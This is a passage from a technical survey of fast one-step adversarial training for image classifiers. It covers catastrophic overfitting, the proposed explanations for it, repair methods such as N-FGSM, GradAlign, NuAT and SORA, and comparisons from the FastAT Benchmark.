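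If the misleading slope is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. The paper calls this attack R+FGSM:

$$x' = x + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(r), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big),$$

where r is a vector of Gaussian noise and α is smaller than ε. The two steps add up to at most ε per coordinate, and the attack still needs only one gradient.

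For example, suppose the loss depends on each coordinate separately, with a slope of −3 within one brightness level of the original value and +1 beyond it. With a budget of 8 levels, the best move is 8 levels up, which lowers the loss by 3 and then raises it by 7, for a net gain of 4. FGSM uses the slope at the original value, −3, so it moves 8 levels down, which lowers the loss by 4. R+FGSM with α = 4 first moves 4 levels up or down at random. The slope is +1 at either point, so the attack then moves 4 levels up, ending at either the best point or the original value. Its average gain is 2 per coordinate.

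For ImageNet, the researchers used the version of this attack that targets the least likely class, with α at half of ε and ε at 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0 per cent of unaltered images. The table gives their error rates under attack:

| Attack | Gradients | Ordinary Inception v3 | One-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
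| Two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

A random step followed by one gradient step caused more errors in the trained network than two gradient steps did, so the gradient at the original image was less useful to the attack than a random direction. Masking was milder in a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps remained the stronger attack.

The masking was also uneven across images. For 500 correctly classified images, the researchers looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that aligned with the gradient and changed the label. At budgets of 10 levels or more, they found none for about 80 per cent of the images and at least 90 for most of the others.

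Training with a random step does not necessarily prevent the problem, even though the step exposes it in testing. An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples reached over 90 per cent accuracy against R+FGSM but only 18.0 per cent against 20-step PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that Mądry and colleagues had also found that FGSM training works only for small perturbations. In their CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255, FGSM training ended with 0.00 per cent accuracy under a strong PGD attack in all five runs, while training against PGD-10 averaged 50.48 per cent.

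### The course of catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can work for a while before it fails, and testing only the finished network can hide this. Wong, Rice and Kolter found in 2020 that networks trained this way often become fairly robust to PGD and then lose this robustness within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). They called this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, gives a definition that others can apply to a training log. PGD-10 accuracy on validation images must fall by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10 per cent for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30 per cent.

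Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting in that it is a gradual decline in test robustness and also affects multi-step training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports a typical case at 8/255, in which robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.8 per cent to 42.5 per cent at the end of training. Catastrophic overfitting also differs from the collapse of BERT on toxic comments, which lowered the score on ordinary inputs.

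Pan trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. In three runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. A log with one entry per epoch shows only that PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent, so Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one:

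| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD perturbation | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In runs with more frequent measurements, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Once the training attack stopped finding errors, the network was in effect training on harmless images, which probably explains its higher accuracy on unaltered images.

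A weak multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86 per cent while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Someone monitoring training with PGD-3 would have concluded that robustness was improving.

During catastrophic overfitting, images fail in quick succession and in a fairly consistent order. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images and found that those that started with the smallest margin (the true class's logit minus the highest other logit) tended to fail first. About 16 per cent of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one. The order was similar in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

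Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same pattern around epoch 23 in their own training, with PGD accuracy falling from 40.1 to 0.0 per cent as FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Such high FGSM accuracy resembles label leaking, but another possible reason is that a network trained only on perturbed images does worse on clean ones. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, using FGSM with a random start at 16/255. After the collapse, its accuracy was 39.40 per cent on clean images, 47.41 per cent under FGSM and 52.36 per cent on images with only the random starting noise, which does not depend on the label.

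The collapse is more likely with larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found little difference between one-step and multi-step training up to 6/255. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, but only at larger budgets than FGSM training did. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, it collapsed after three epochs with a random start but did not collapse without one, the reverse of the usual order on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

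### Lost local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the input gradient is the same throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how much it changes, using a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)\Big].$$

Each coordinate of η is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, so the formula compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. A value of 1 means the two always point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are nearly perpendicular. The measure ignores changes in the gradient's length.

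Before the collapse, PGD never raised the average loss to more than 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so the single step was finding nearly the worst perturbation. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Alignment was already 0.85 in the untrained ResNet-18. For a very wide network with one convolutional layer and random weights, Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment cannot be below 0.5, however large the perturbation budget. This helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

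They then reproduced the collapse at 10/255 in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. Its output was slightly negative on most image patches, so the ReLU units that followed were off. A little random noise pushed nearly half of the outputs above zero and switched those units on.

If every patch has equal weight, a filter's alignment is the number of patches active both with and without noise, divided by the square root of the product of the number active with noise and the number active without it. For example, if 2 of 100 patches are active in the clean image and 50 are active after adding noise, including the same 2, the alignment is $2/\sqrt{2 \times 50} = 0.2$.

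Setting the edge-detecting filter to zero raised the network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. This shows that the filter caused the non-linearity in that network, but not that the non-linearity caused the loss of robustness. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters that were responsible.

A better test of cause is to keep the gradient aligned during training and see whether the collapse still occurs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this by adding a misalignment penalty, GradAlign, to the loss. With it, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget they tried, up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. Together with Pan's finding that the attack's direction deteriorates before robustness falls, this is good evidence that lost linearity is a cause of the collapse. However, Zhao and colleagues report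 that training with GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255. The penalty may have been too weak in their setup to keep the gradients aligned, or aligning gradients with those at random points may not be enough to preserve linearity along the attack's direction.

### Overshooting steps and falling losses

Kim, Lee and Lee proposed in 2021 that one-step training fails because it always uses the full step. A network can learn to classify the end point correctly while still misclassifying points closer to the original image along the same line, as in the earlier example where a full step overshot the peak of the loss. Training never includes those closer points, so it doesn't correct the errors there.

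Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran two experiments relevant to this idea. In the first, they trained with FGSM steps of 7/255 and tested at 8/255. They stopped each run before any collapse and got 45.35 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 36.35 per cent for steps of 8/255, so step length matters. In the second, they trained with PGD-10 but pushed every coordinate of the final perturbation to the limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 50.64 per cent, as good as with ordinary PGD. Training only on full-length perturbations is therefore harmless if the attack finds a good direction.

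Pan's result with PGD-3 also fits poorly with a simple overshoot. PGD-3 moves each coordinate by at most 6/255 from where it starts, yet the collapsed network classified 86 per cent of the attack's examples correctly. If errors were common at shorter distances in the attack's direction, PGD-3 should have found more of them. But it checks only its final point and can change direction between steps, so the result does not rule out a simple overshoot.

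In 2023, Lin, Yu and Liu studied individual training examples whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it. Training on such an example teaches the network to do well on an input that is easier than the original. The slightly negative correlation in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* suggests that the attack can lower the loss on average for one-step-trained networks. The R+FGSM experiments suggest why: the loss can have a slope close to the image that doesn't continue farther away, so a full step based on that slope can lower the loss. A penalty aimed at these examples has not reliably prevented the collapse. In benchmark results that Pan reproduces, robust accuracy with the penalty varied so much between runs on one of three datasets that some runs probably collapsed.

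Both proposals require the loss to be somewhat nonlinear near the image. If the gradient were constant throughout the budget, the loss would rise steadily along the FGSM step and reach its maximum at the end, so the step could neither skip over an error closer to the image nor lower the loss. Nonlinearity can also cause a third failure, in which the loss rises all along the step but a perturbation in another direction would raise it much more. Measuring the loss at several points along the FGSM line would distinguish these cases for each image and would take only a few extra forward passes.

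### Perturbations as triggers, and forgotten features

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the loss surface bends because the network learns to use the perturbation as a trigger. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a fixed pattern to some training images so that the model later assigns a chosen class to any image with that pattern. A related method makes a dataset "unlearnable" by adding patterns that match the correct labels, so that a model learns the patterns instead of the pictures. On this account, the perturbations that a network generates during FGSM training have a similar effect on it. The network develops one pathway that responds to the picture and another that responds to the perturbation.

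To test this, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the sign perturbations for each class and rewarded the network for making each new perturbation different from its class average, which removes patterns common to a class. The collapse then disappeared for two one-step training methods on two networks and two datasets. For example, with a random start on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, ResNet-18 finished with 21.00 per cent accuracy under PGD-50 instead of 0.00.

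This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation would be, but it may change more than the trigger. As printed, the reward depends on the gradient's sign, which is flat almost everywhere, so the training code presumably uses a smooth substitute. Any term that works through the input gradient could also make that gradient steadier, and this alone might prevent the collapse.

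Zhao and colleagues' other measurements are hard to reconcile with a strong trigger. A useful trigger should differ between classes. In their stable network, the perturbations formed separate groups by class, but after the collapse the groups overlapped completely. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as evidence of a second pathway, and concede that the class-specific pattern contributes only marginally in FGSM-MEP, a method that starts each attack from earlier perturbations. Adding the average perturbation of one class to images of another would be a more direct test. If the network has learned triggers, its predictions should shift towards the first class. Lost linearity alone gives no reason to expect that shift.

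They also fine-tuned collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch, a standard way to remove backdoors. This made adversarial training stable again for a while, but the collapse tended to return. Evidently, training on clean images can weaken what the network has learned from the perturbations, but further FGSM training reinforces it.

Wei and colleagues offer a different account of what changes inside the network. They distinguish features that belong to a single class from cross-class features, such as wheels, which cars and trucks share. To measure reliance on cross-class features, they calculate how much each feature of the last hidden layer contributes to the correct class's logit and average this over the adversarial examples of that class. This gives one vector per class. They then add up the positive cosine similarities between all pairs of these vectors.

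In multi-step training at 8/255, this sum peaked at 25.6 and fell to 9.0 as robust overfitting set in. Wei and colleagues argue that a feature shared across classes also raises the logits of wrong classes, so the network eventually drops it to reduce the training loss, even though it helps on new images. In one-step training the sum fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, and they conclude that losing these shared features is a mechanism there too.

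The evidence for that conclusion is only a correlation. The sum is computed on adversarial examples, and a network that has just lost nearly all its accuracy on those examples will probably use its features differently on them, whatever caused the drop. The account also doesn't explain why robustness disappears within a hundred batches in one case and declines over many epochs in the other. Testing it would require forcing a network to keep the shared features during FGSM training.

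### Weight drift

Pan looked at the weights instead of the inputs. His training setup kept an exponential moving average of the weights, updated after each batch to 99.95 per cent of the old average plus 0.05 per cent of the current weights. The averaged network kept 44 to 46 per cent accuracy under PGD-10 while the network with the current weights collapsed. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69 to 77 per cent of its initial value along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level.

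Pan concludes that random variation in the updates moved the network's weights in a direction where the training loss is nearly flat, rather than toward a better solution to the training problem. The gradient along that direction is close to zero, so training does little to bring the weights back. This would explain why a network that was robust an epoch earlier does not recover.

The loss may be less flat than the percentage suggests. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which lowers the target probability of the true class to about 0.64 and gives each of the other nine classes about 0.04. The loss therefore cannot fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, a 7.5 per cent change from a loss of 1.9 is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range between those two values.

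The averaged network also survives partly because the latest 100 batches contribute only about 5 per cent of the average, so it would stay close to its old value after any sudden change. Pan's stronger evidence is that in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark, the averaged network did not collapse before training ended.

His argument for why averaging helps is informal and not quite consistent. He assumes that the drift is stationary, so its typical size stays the same, but also that its squared size grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second assumption describes a random walk, whose running average also grows, only more slowly.

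Pan tested the idea by resetting the weights to their average when validation robustness dropped. He trained the network with a modified one-step method that also penalises differences between its outputs on clean and adversarial images. A single reset at a fixed epoch brought one run to about 50 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, while a reset one epoch too late left the same run at about 8 per cent. The position of the weights therefore matters, and the network can recover if they are moved back early enough.

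The same approach failed with plain FGSM training. Continuously pulling the weights towards their average left 0.00 per cent accuracy, and repeated resets did no better than keeping the averaged weights. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which carries the average along with it. Such a bias means that something in plain FGSM training pushes the weights towards the collapse, so random drift cannot fully explain the collapse in this method, even though this is where Pan measured the drift.

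### How far the explanations are compatible

Weight drift is compatible with every account of the loss surface, because drift is a change in the weights during training, and those accounts describe how the loss varies with the input. The FGSM loss can stay nearly constant as the weights drift, even while the network's input gradients start to change direction sharply within the perturbation budget. The trigger account could supply the bias that Pan's explanation lacks. If responding to the perturbation lowers the training loss even slightly, FGSM training will push the weights toward that response at every update.

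Studies disagree about where in the network the damage is. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights, and that penalising these outliers prevented the collapse. The small network of Andriushchenko and Flammarion is consistent with this, since its edge-detecting filter grew much larger than the other three. Pan found that the damage was spread out. Restoring the healthy weights in the layers that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3 to 13.3 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent for the healthy network. Both findings may be correct, because Zhao and colleagues used a budget twice as large, and a weight can be large without having changed much during the collapse. Removing the outliers from a network that has collapsed at the usual budget of 8/255 would help to show whether a few weights are responsible there too.

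## Repairs to one-step training and how they compare

The best-known repair to FGSM training adds random noise to each image before taking the gradient. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported in *Fast Is Better than Free* that this small change made one-step training about as effective as multi-step training. Later repairs change the noise, the starting point, the loss or the weights, and most need some extra computation or memory.

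### Training with a random start

For each batch, the algorithm of Wong and colleagues does the following:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ, with every coordinate chosen uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Clip every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the loss at x + δ.

Steps 2 and 4 each take one forward and one backward pass, so an epoch needs about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

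The step size α may be larger than ε, because step 3 brings the perturbation back within the budget. For example, if ε is 8 brightness levels, α is 10 and the gradient points up, a coordinate that starts at −5 ends at 5, while one that starts at 3 would reach 13, so the algorithm clips it to 8. The 62.5 per cent of coordinates that start at −2 or higher all end at the limit. If α is 16, even a coordinate that starts at −8 reaches the limit, so every coordinate ends 8 levels from its original value, as in FGSM, and the noise affects only where the algorithm computes the gradient.

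Wong and colleagues compared these settings on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a variant of ResNet-18. They tested each network with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points:

| Start | Step size | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| Zero, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 min |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 min |
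| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| Random, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 min |
| PGD with seven steps | – | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

Starting from the previous batch's perturbation, which was computed for different images, worked almost as well as starting from random noise. With a step size of 16/255, training collapsed even with a random start.

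The claim that this training matches PGD relies on a comparison with the 45.80 per cent that Mądry and colleagues had published for a different network and a weaker test attack. On the same network and with the same training techniques, PGD training scored 4.6 points higher than the best random-start setting. Using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, Wong and colleagues' one-step training reached 45 per cent robust accuracy in about 6 minutes. PGD training with the same techniques took 17.5 minutes, less than three times as long. The original PGD code took more than 80 hours on the same hardware, so most of the speedup came from these techniques rather than from using one step.

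To check that the robustness was real, Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and used mixed-integer programming to calculate the exact share of digits that no perturbation of size 0.1 could make each network misclassify. The share was 96.8 per cent for one-step training with a random start and 96.7 per cent for PGD training. This calculation is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so researchers still have to use attacks to estimate their robustness.

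### Why the noise helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that training needs perturbations from the whole budget, including its interior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected this, because their PGD training worked just as well when they pushed every coordinate to the limit. They argued instead that the random start shortens the average perturbation. For an input with d coordinates and a step size α between 0 and 2ε, they proved that

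$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}} .$$

The expression under the second root is the average squared change to one coordinate. A fraction α/(2ε) of the coordinates end at the limit and contribute ε² each, while the rest end inside it.

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, the bound is about 0.89 times the length of an FGSM perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, that is the length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by about 7/255. The error from curvature grows with the square of the length, so it falls by about a fifth for the same curvature. With a step of 2ε, the bound equals FGSM's length, and this setting collapsed in the table.

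If length is what matters, a shorter FGSM step should work without noise. With early stopping, training with the 7/255 steps described earlier reached 45.35 per cent robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60 per cent reached with a random start.

The random start only postpones the collapse. In their experiments it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. At 16/255, the random-start network reached 22.24 per cent robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 30.65 per cent for training against PGD-10. At 8/255, the collapse returns if training runs longer. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, saw it at about epoch 20 with plain FGSM and epoch 74 with a random start.

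Noise must help in some way besides shortening the perturbation, because N-FGSM works with longer perturbations. This method, proposed by de Jorge and colleagues in 2022, draws the noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the result. For example, noise of up to 2ε followed by a step of ε gives a perturbation about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's. In the benchmark below, N-FGSM produces more robust networks than the ordinary random start, and its results vary much less between runs. This may be because strong noise hides any regular pattern the network could learn to recognise in the perturbation. N-FGSM needs no more passes than random-start training.

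### Free training and aligned gradients

"Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, saves computation by getting the gradients for both the weights and the input from the same backward pass. The trainer updates the weights and the perturbation together, then repeats this on the same batch, typically four or eight times, before moving to the next. The trainer makes correspondingly fewer passes through the dataset to keep the total computation equal to that of ordinary training.

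The perturbation carries over between repetitions and between batches, so each attack starts from a non-zero point, an idea that Wong and colleagues adopted. Free training needs one forward and backward pass per update instead of two, but it needs more updates. On ImageNet at 2/255, free training took 52 hours to reach 43.28 per cent robust accuracy, while random-start FGSM reached 43.43 per cent in 12 hours. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that free training also collapses at larger budgets.

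GradAlign, their own repair, adds a penalty to the training loss when the input gradient at the image and the one at a random point within the budget differ in direction. It ignores the length of the gradients, unlike the gradient penalties discussed earlier for deep networks, so it does not directly make the loss flatter. Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as plain FGSM training because it requires backpropagating through the gradient calculation.

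### Starting from earlier perturbations

Jia and colleagues noticed that two-step PGD did not collapse in 110 epochs. Its second step is an FGSM step from a point that is already adversarial, so they looked for a way to get such a starting point without computing an extra gradient. They tried three sources: the perturbations from the previous batch, the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, and a running combination of the gradient signs from all earlier epochs.

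They also added a consistency term to the loss, which penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and end of the step. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy:

| Starting perturbation | Without consistency term | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch | 43.30% | 47.47% |
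| Previous epoch | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| All earlier epochs | 43.99% | 49.00% |

Without the consistency term, all three reused starts avoided the collapse. With the term, the random start also avoided the collapse and gained nearly ten points. Much of the method's robustness therefore comes from the consistency term. Training took 51 minutes without the term, the same as with a random start, and 73 minutes with it.

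Storing a 32-bit perturbation at 224 by 224 pixels for each of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training images would take roughly 770 gigabytes, so Jia and colleagues used only the previous batch's perturbations on ImageNet. At 8/255, the network trained this way kept 14.33 per cent accuracy under PGD-50, while the random-start network's accuracy had collapsed to zero.

### Consistent outputs and label information

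NuAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies a consistency term to a whole batch. It uses a matrix in which each row is the change in one image's logits under attack, with a column for each class. NuAT penalises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For example, if two images' logits change by (1, 0) and (0, 1), the nuclear norm is 2. If both change by (1, 0), it is about 1.41, although the individual changes are just as large. The penalty is therefore smaller when the attack changes every image's logits in the same direction. Pan describes it the opposite way, as a penalty on changes concentrated in a few directions.

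LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training. This suggests a connection with label leaking, in which the network identifies the true label from the perturbation. Both methods still make the attack with one gradient step, but their training takes about a third to a half longer than training with a random start.

### Choosing the step size from curvature

A step that is too long can overshoot the peak of the loss. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, estimate where that peak lies from two gradients that one-step training already computes. Let g be the input gradient before the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope of the loss along p is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p \cdot g'$ at the end. If the slope changes steadily between them, the loss peaks at a step size of

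$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1} .$$

In the earlier example of a loss that changes by $d - 2d^2$, the slope is 1 at the start and −3 after a full step of 1, so r is −3 and the formula gives a step of 0.25, where the loss peaks. If r is 1 or more, the slope is not falling, and the longest permitted step is best.

SORA computes g′ with little extra computation by extending the backward pass that updates the weights as far as the input. This happens after the attack on the current batch, so SORA keeps a running average of r and uses the resulting step size for the next batch. It also replaces α in the numerator with a fixed 0.02 and caps the result at 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the cap applies whenever r is above about 0.68. Each coordinate starts at a random point and moves by a random amount between zero and this step size.

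On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at the cap after the first few batches, so the curvature estimate hardly mattered. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a medical-image dataset on which one-step training collapses easily. Removing the adaptive step size lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56 to 17.23 per cent. Removing the random sampling lowered it only to 45.35 per cent, although Teymourian and colleagues present varied perturbations as an important part of the repair.

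A drop in the cosine between g and g′ can also serve as a warning. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to drop about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. GradAlign's measure fell at about the same time, but computing it requires an extra gradient.

### Resetting the weights to their average

Pan's repair keeps the attack unchanged and intervenes when robustness starts to fall. After every epoch, the trainer measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the trainer replaces the weights with their running average. In 600 epochs of healthy training, the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, but it was at least 9.6 points in the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse.

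The reset needs no extra passes, because the trainer already runs this validation to choose a checkpoint. But Pan combines it with a training method that uses both the nuclear norm and an image-by-image consistency term, which needs three forward passes per update. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

On CIFAR-10, the combination averaged 50.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, none of which collapsed. Without the reset, two of four runs ended near 7.5 per cent. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53 per cent. Only one of the four runs needed the reset, so there is little evidence that it works reliably. The reset also depends on an average that is still robust, and it could not rescue plain FGSM training.

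### The FastAT Benchmark

Published results for these methods come from different networks, training lengths and learning rates. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty of them and trained each three times per dataset, for 100 epochs each time, with the same optimiser and data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Every one-step method also used a running average of the weights.

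| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Standard deviation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 0.30 | 33 min |
| Random start | 43.09% | 5.33 | 32 min |
| Free training | 44.34% | 0.17 | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 0.62 | 94 min |
| Earlier perturbations | 49.89% | 0.08 | 44 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 0.15 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 0.18 | 49 min |
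| PGD | 44.33% | 0.08 | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 0.15 | 117 min |

The best one-step methods scored within half a point of PGD with weight averaging, which took 2.4 times as long as NuAT and 3.7 times as long as the random start. N-FGSM scored 2.7 points lower than PGD but took little more than a quarter of the time. GradAlign is the hardest to justify here, since it took almost three times as long as N-FGSM to reach about the same robustness.

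The fair comparison for NuAT is PGD training with weight averaging, because plain PGD is the only row in the table without it. Averaging alone raised PGD from 44.33 to 50.49 per cent and added about one minute. It therefore accounts for all of NuAT's lead of nearly six points over plain PGD, and that lead is not evidence that one-step training is more robust.

The benchmark's controls make it more informative than a collection of published scores, but it includes its authors' own methods. Pan co-authored LIET and three other entries. Independent replications would be useful, particularly where methods differ by only a few tenths of a point.

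### How choosing a checkpoint hides collapse

Plain FGSM training collapses at this budget, yet the benchmark lists it at 37.28 per cent. Pan and Yao report the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so the result for a run that collapses at epoch 20 comes from a network saved before the collapse. That network has completed a fraction of its training, and its accuracy on unaltered images is only 69.17 per cent. Weight averaging also hides the collapse, because the averaged weights can stay robust after the current weights have failed.

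Jia and colleagues show the effect by comparing the best and last checkpoints from the same run. With a random start on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.07 per cent at the best checkpoint to 0.00 at the last, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73.81 to 83.82 per cent. Their own method with all earlier epochs had the same score at both checkpoints.

A large standard deviation can be a sign that some runs collapsed. The random start averaged 43.09 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.33. One early collapse would explain both figures, since two runs near 46 per cent and one near 37, the score of plain FGSM, would give roughly that mean and deviation. The individual scores could also have been spread differently.

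Selection can also pick a network that has already collapsed if PGD-10 is too weak to reveal the collapse. ELLE, a 2024 method that encourages local linearity, averaged 50.74 per cent under PGD-10, with a standard deviation of 3.46. Under AutoAttack it averaged 32.46 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25.27, which would fit two runs near 47 per cent and one near 3. In one of Pan's runs, PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images stayed near 59 per cent to the end and so did not reveal that PGD-50 accuracy on the test images had fallen to 25.6 per cent.

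Choosing the best checkpoint is a reasonable way to get a usable network, but it doesn't show whether training is stable. It also adds computation, since a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images after each epoch adds roughly a tenth to the passes that FGSM training needs for CIFAR-10. Reporting the last checkpoint alongside the selected one for every run would show how often a method avoids the collapse.

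### Harder datasets change the ranking

Pan and Yao repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. They describe the ranking as broadly stable, but NuAT went from first among the benchmark's one-step methods to last on CIFAR-100 and close to last on Tiny-ImageNet:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
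| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| Random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| Earlier perturbations | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

LIET stayed close to PGD on all three datasets, and its lead on Tiny-ImageNet is too small to count as a difference. Two of the repairs became much more demanding on that dataset. GradAlign took longer than PGD training, and reusing earlier perturbations needed 18.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.6 for N-FGSM.

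NuAT's failure probably comes from the strength of its penalty. Pan's combined method uses the same nuclear norm, and with the weight that suited CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 11.20 per cent on CIFAR-100. A weight about a third as large raised accuracy to 27.15 per cent, slightly above PGD with weight averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, a weight of a quarter gave 20.47 per cent. Pan reports his search over these weights in AutoAttack accuracy, and if he used those figures to choose the weights, his final scores are somewhat too high. He compared them with the benchmark's existing results for other methods, without retuning those methods.

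The methods differ far more on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and a variant of ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.90 per cent for N-FGSM and 0.77 for GradAlign, both of which had looked dependable on CIFAR-10. It was 10.43 for NuAT, 34.60 for ELLE and 35.54 for SORA. Training against PGD-10 reached 50.70 per cent, 15 points above the best one-step method, which is a much larger gap than on any dataset in the FastAT Benchmark.

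SORA used the same settings on every dataset. This is a practical advantage because searching for better settings can use up the time that one-step training saves. But SORA was not always the best one-step method. With SENet-18, another convolutional network, ELLE scored 39.88 per cent on PathMNIST and SORA scored 34.76. On TissueMNIST, also a medical dataset, N-FGSM was about a point ahead of SORA with the ResNet-18 variant.

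The network also matters. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM did not collapse, so the repairs had no collapse to prevent. It scored 21.91 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 22.21 per cent for two-step PGD. On PathMNIST, the same kind of transformer fell to 8.02 per cent with plain FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues give no standard deviations for these results, and transformers usually need more data than either dataset contains.

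### One-step training under L2 and other norms

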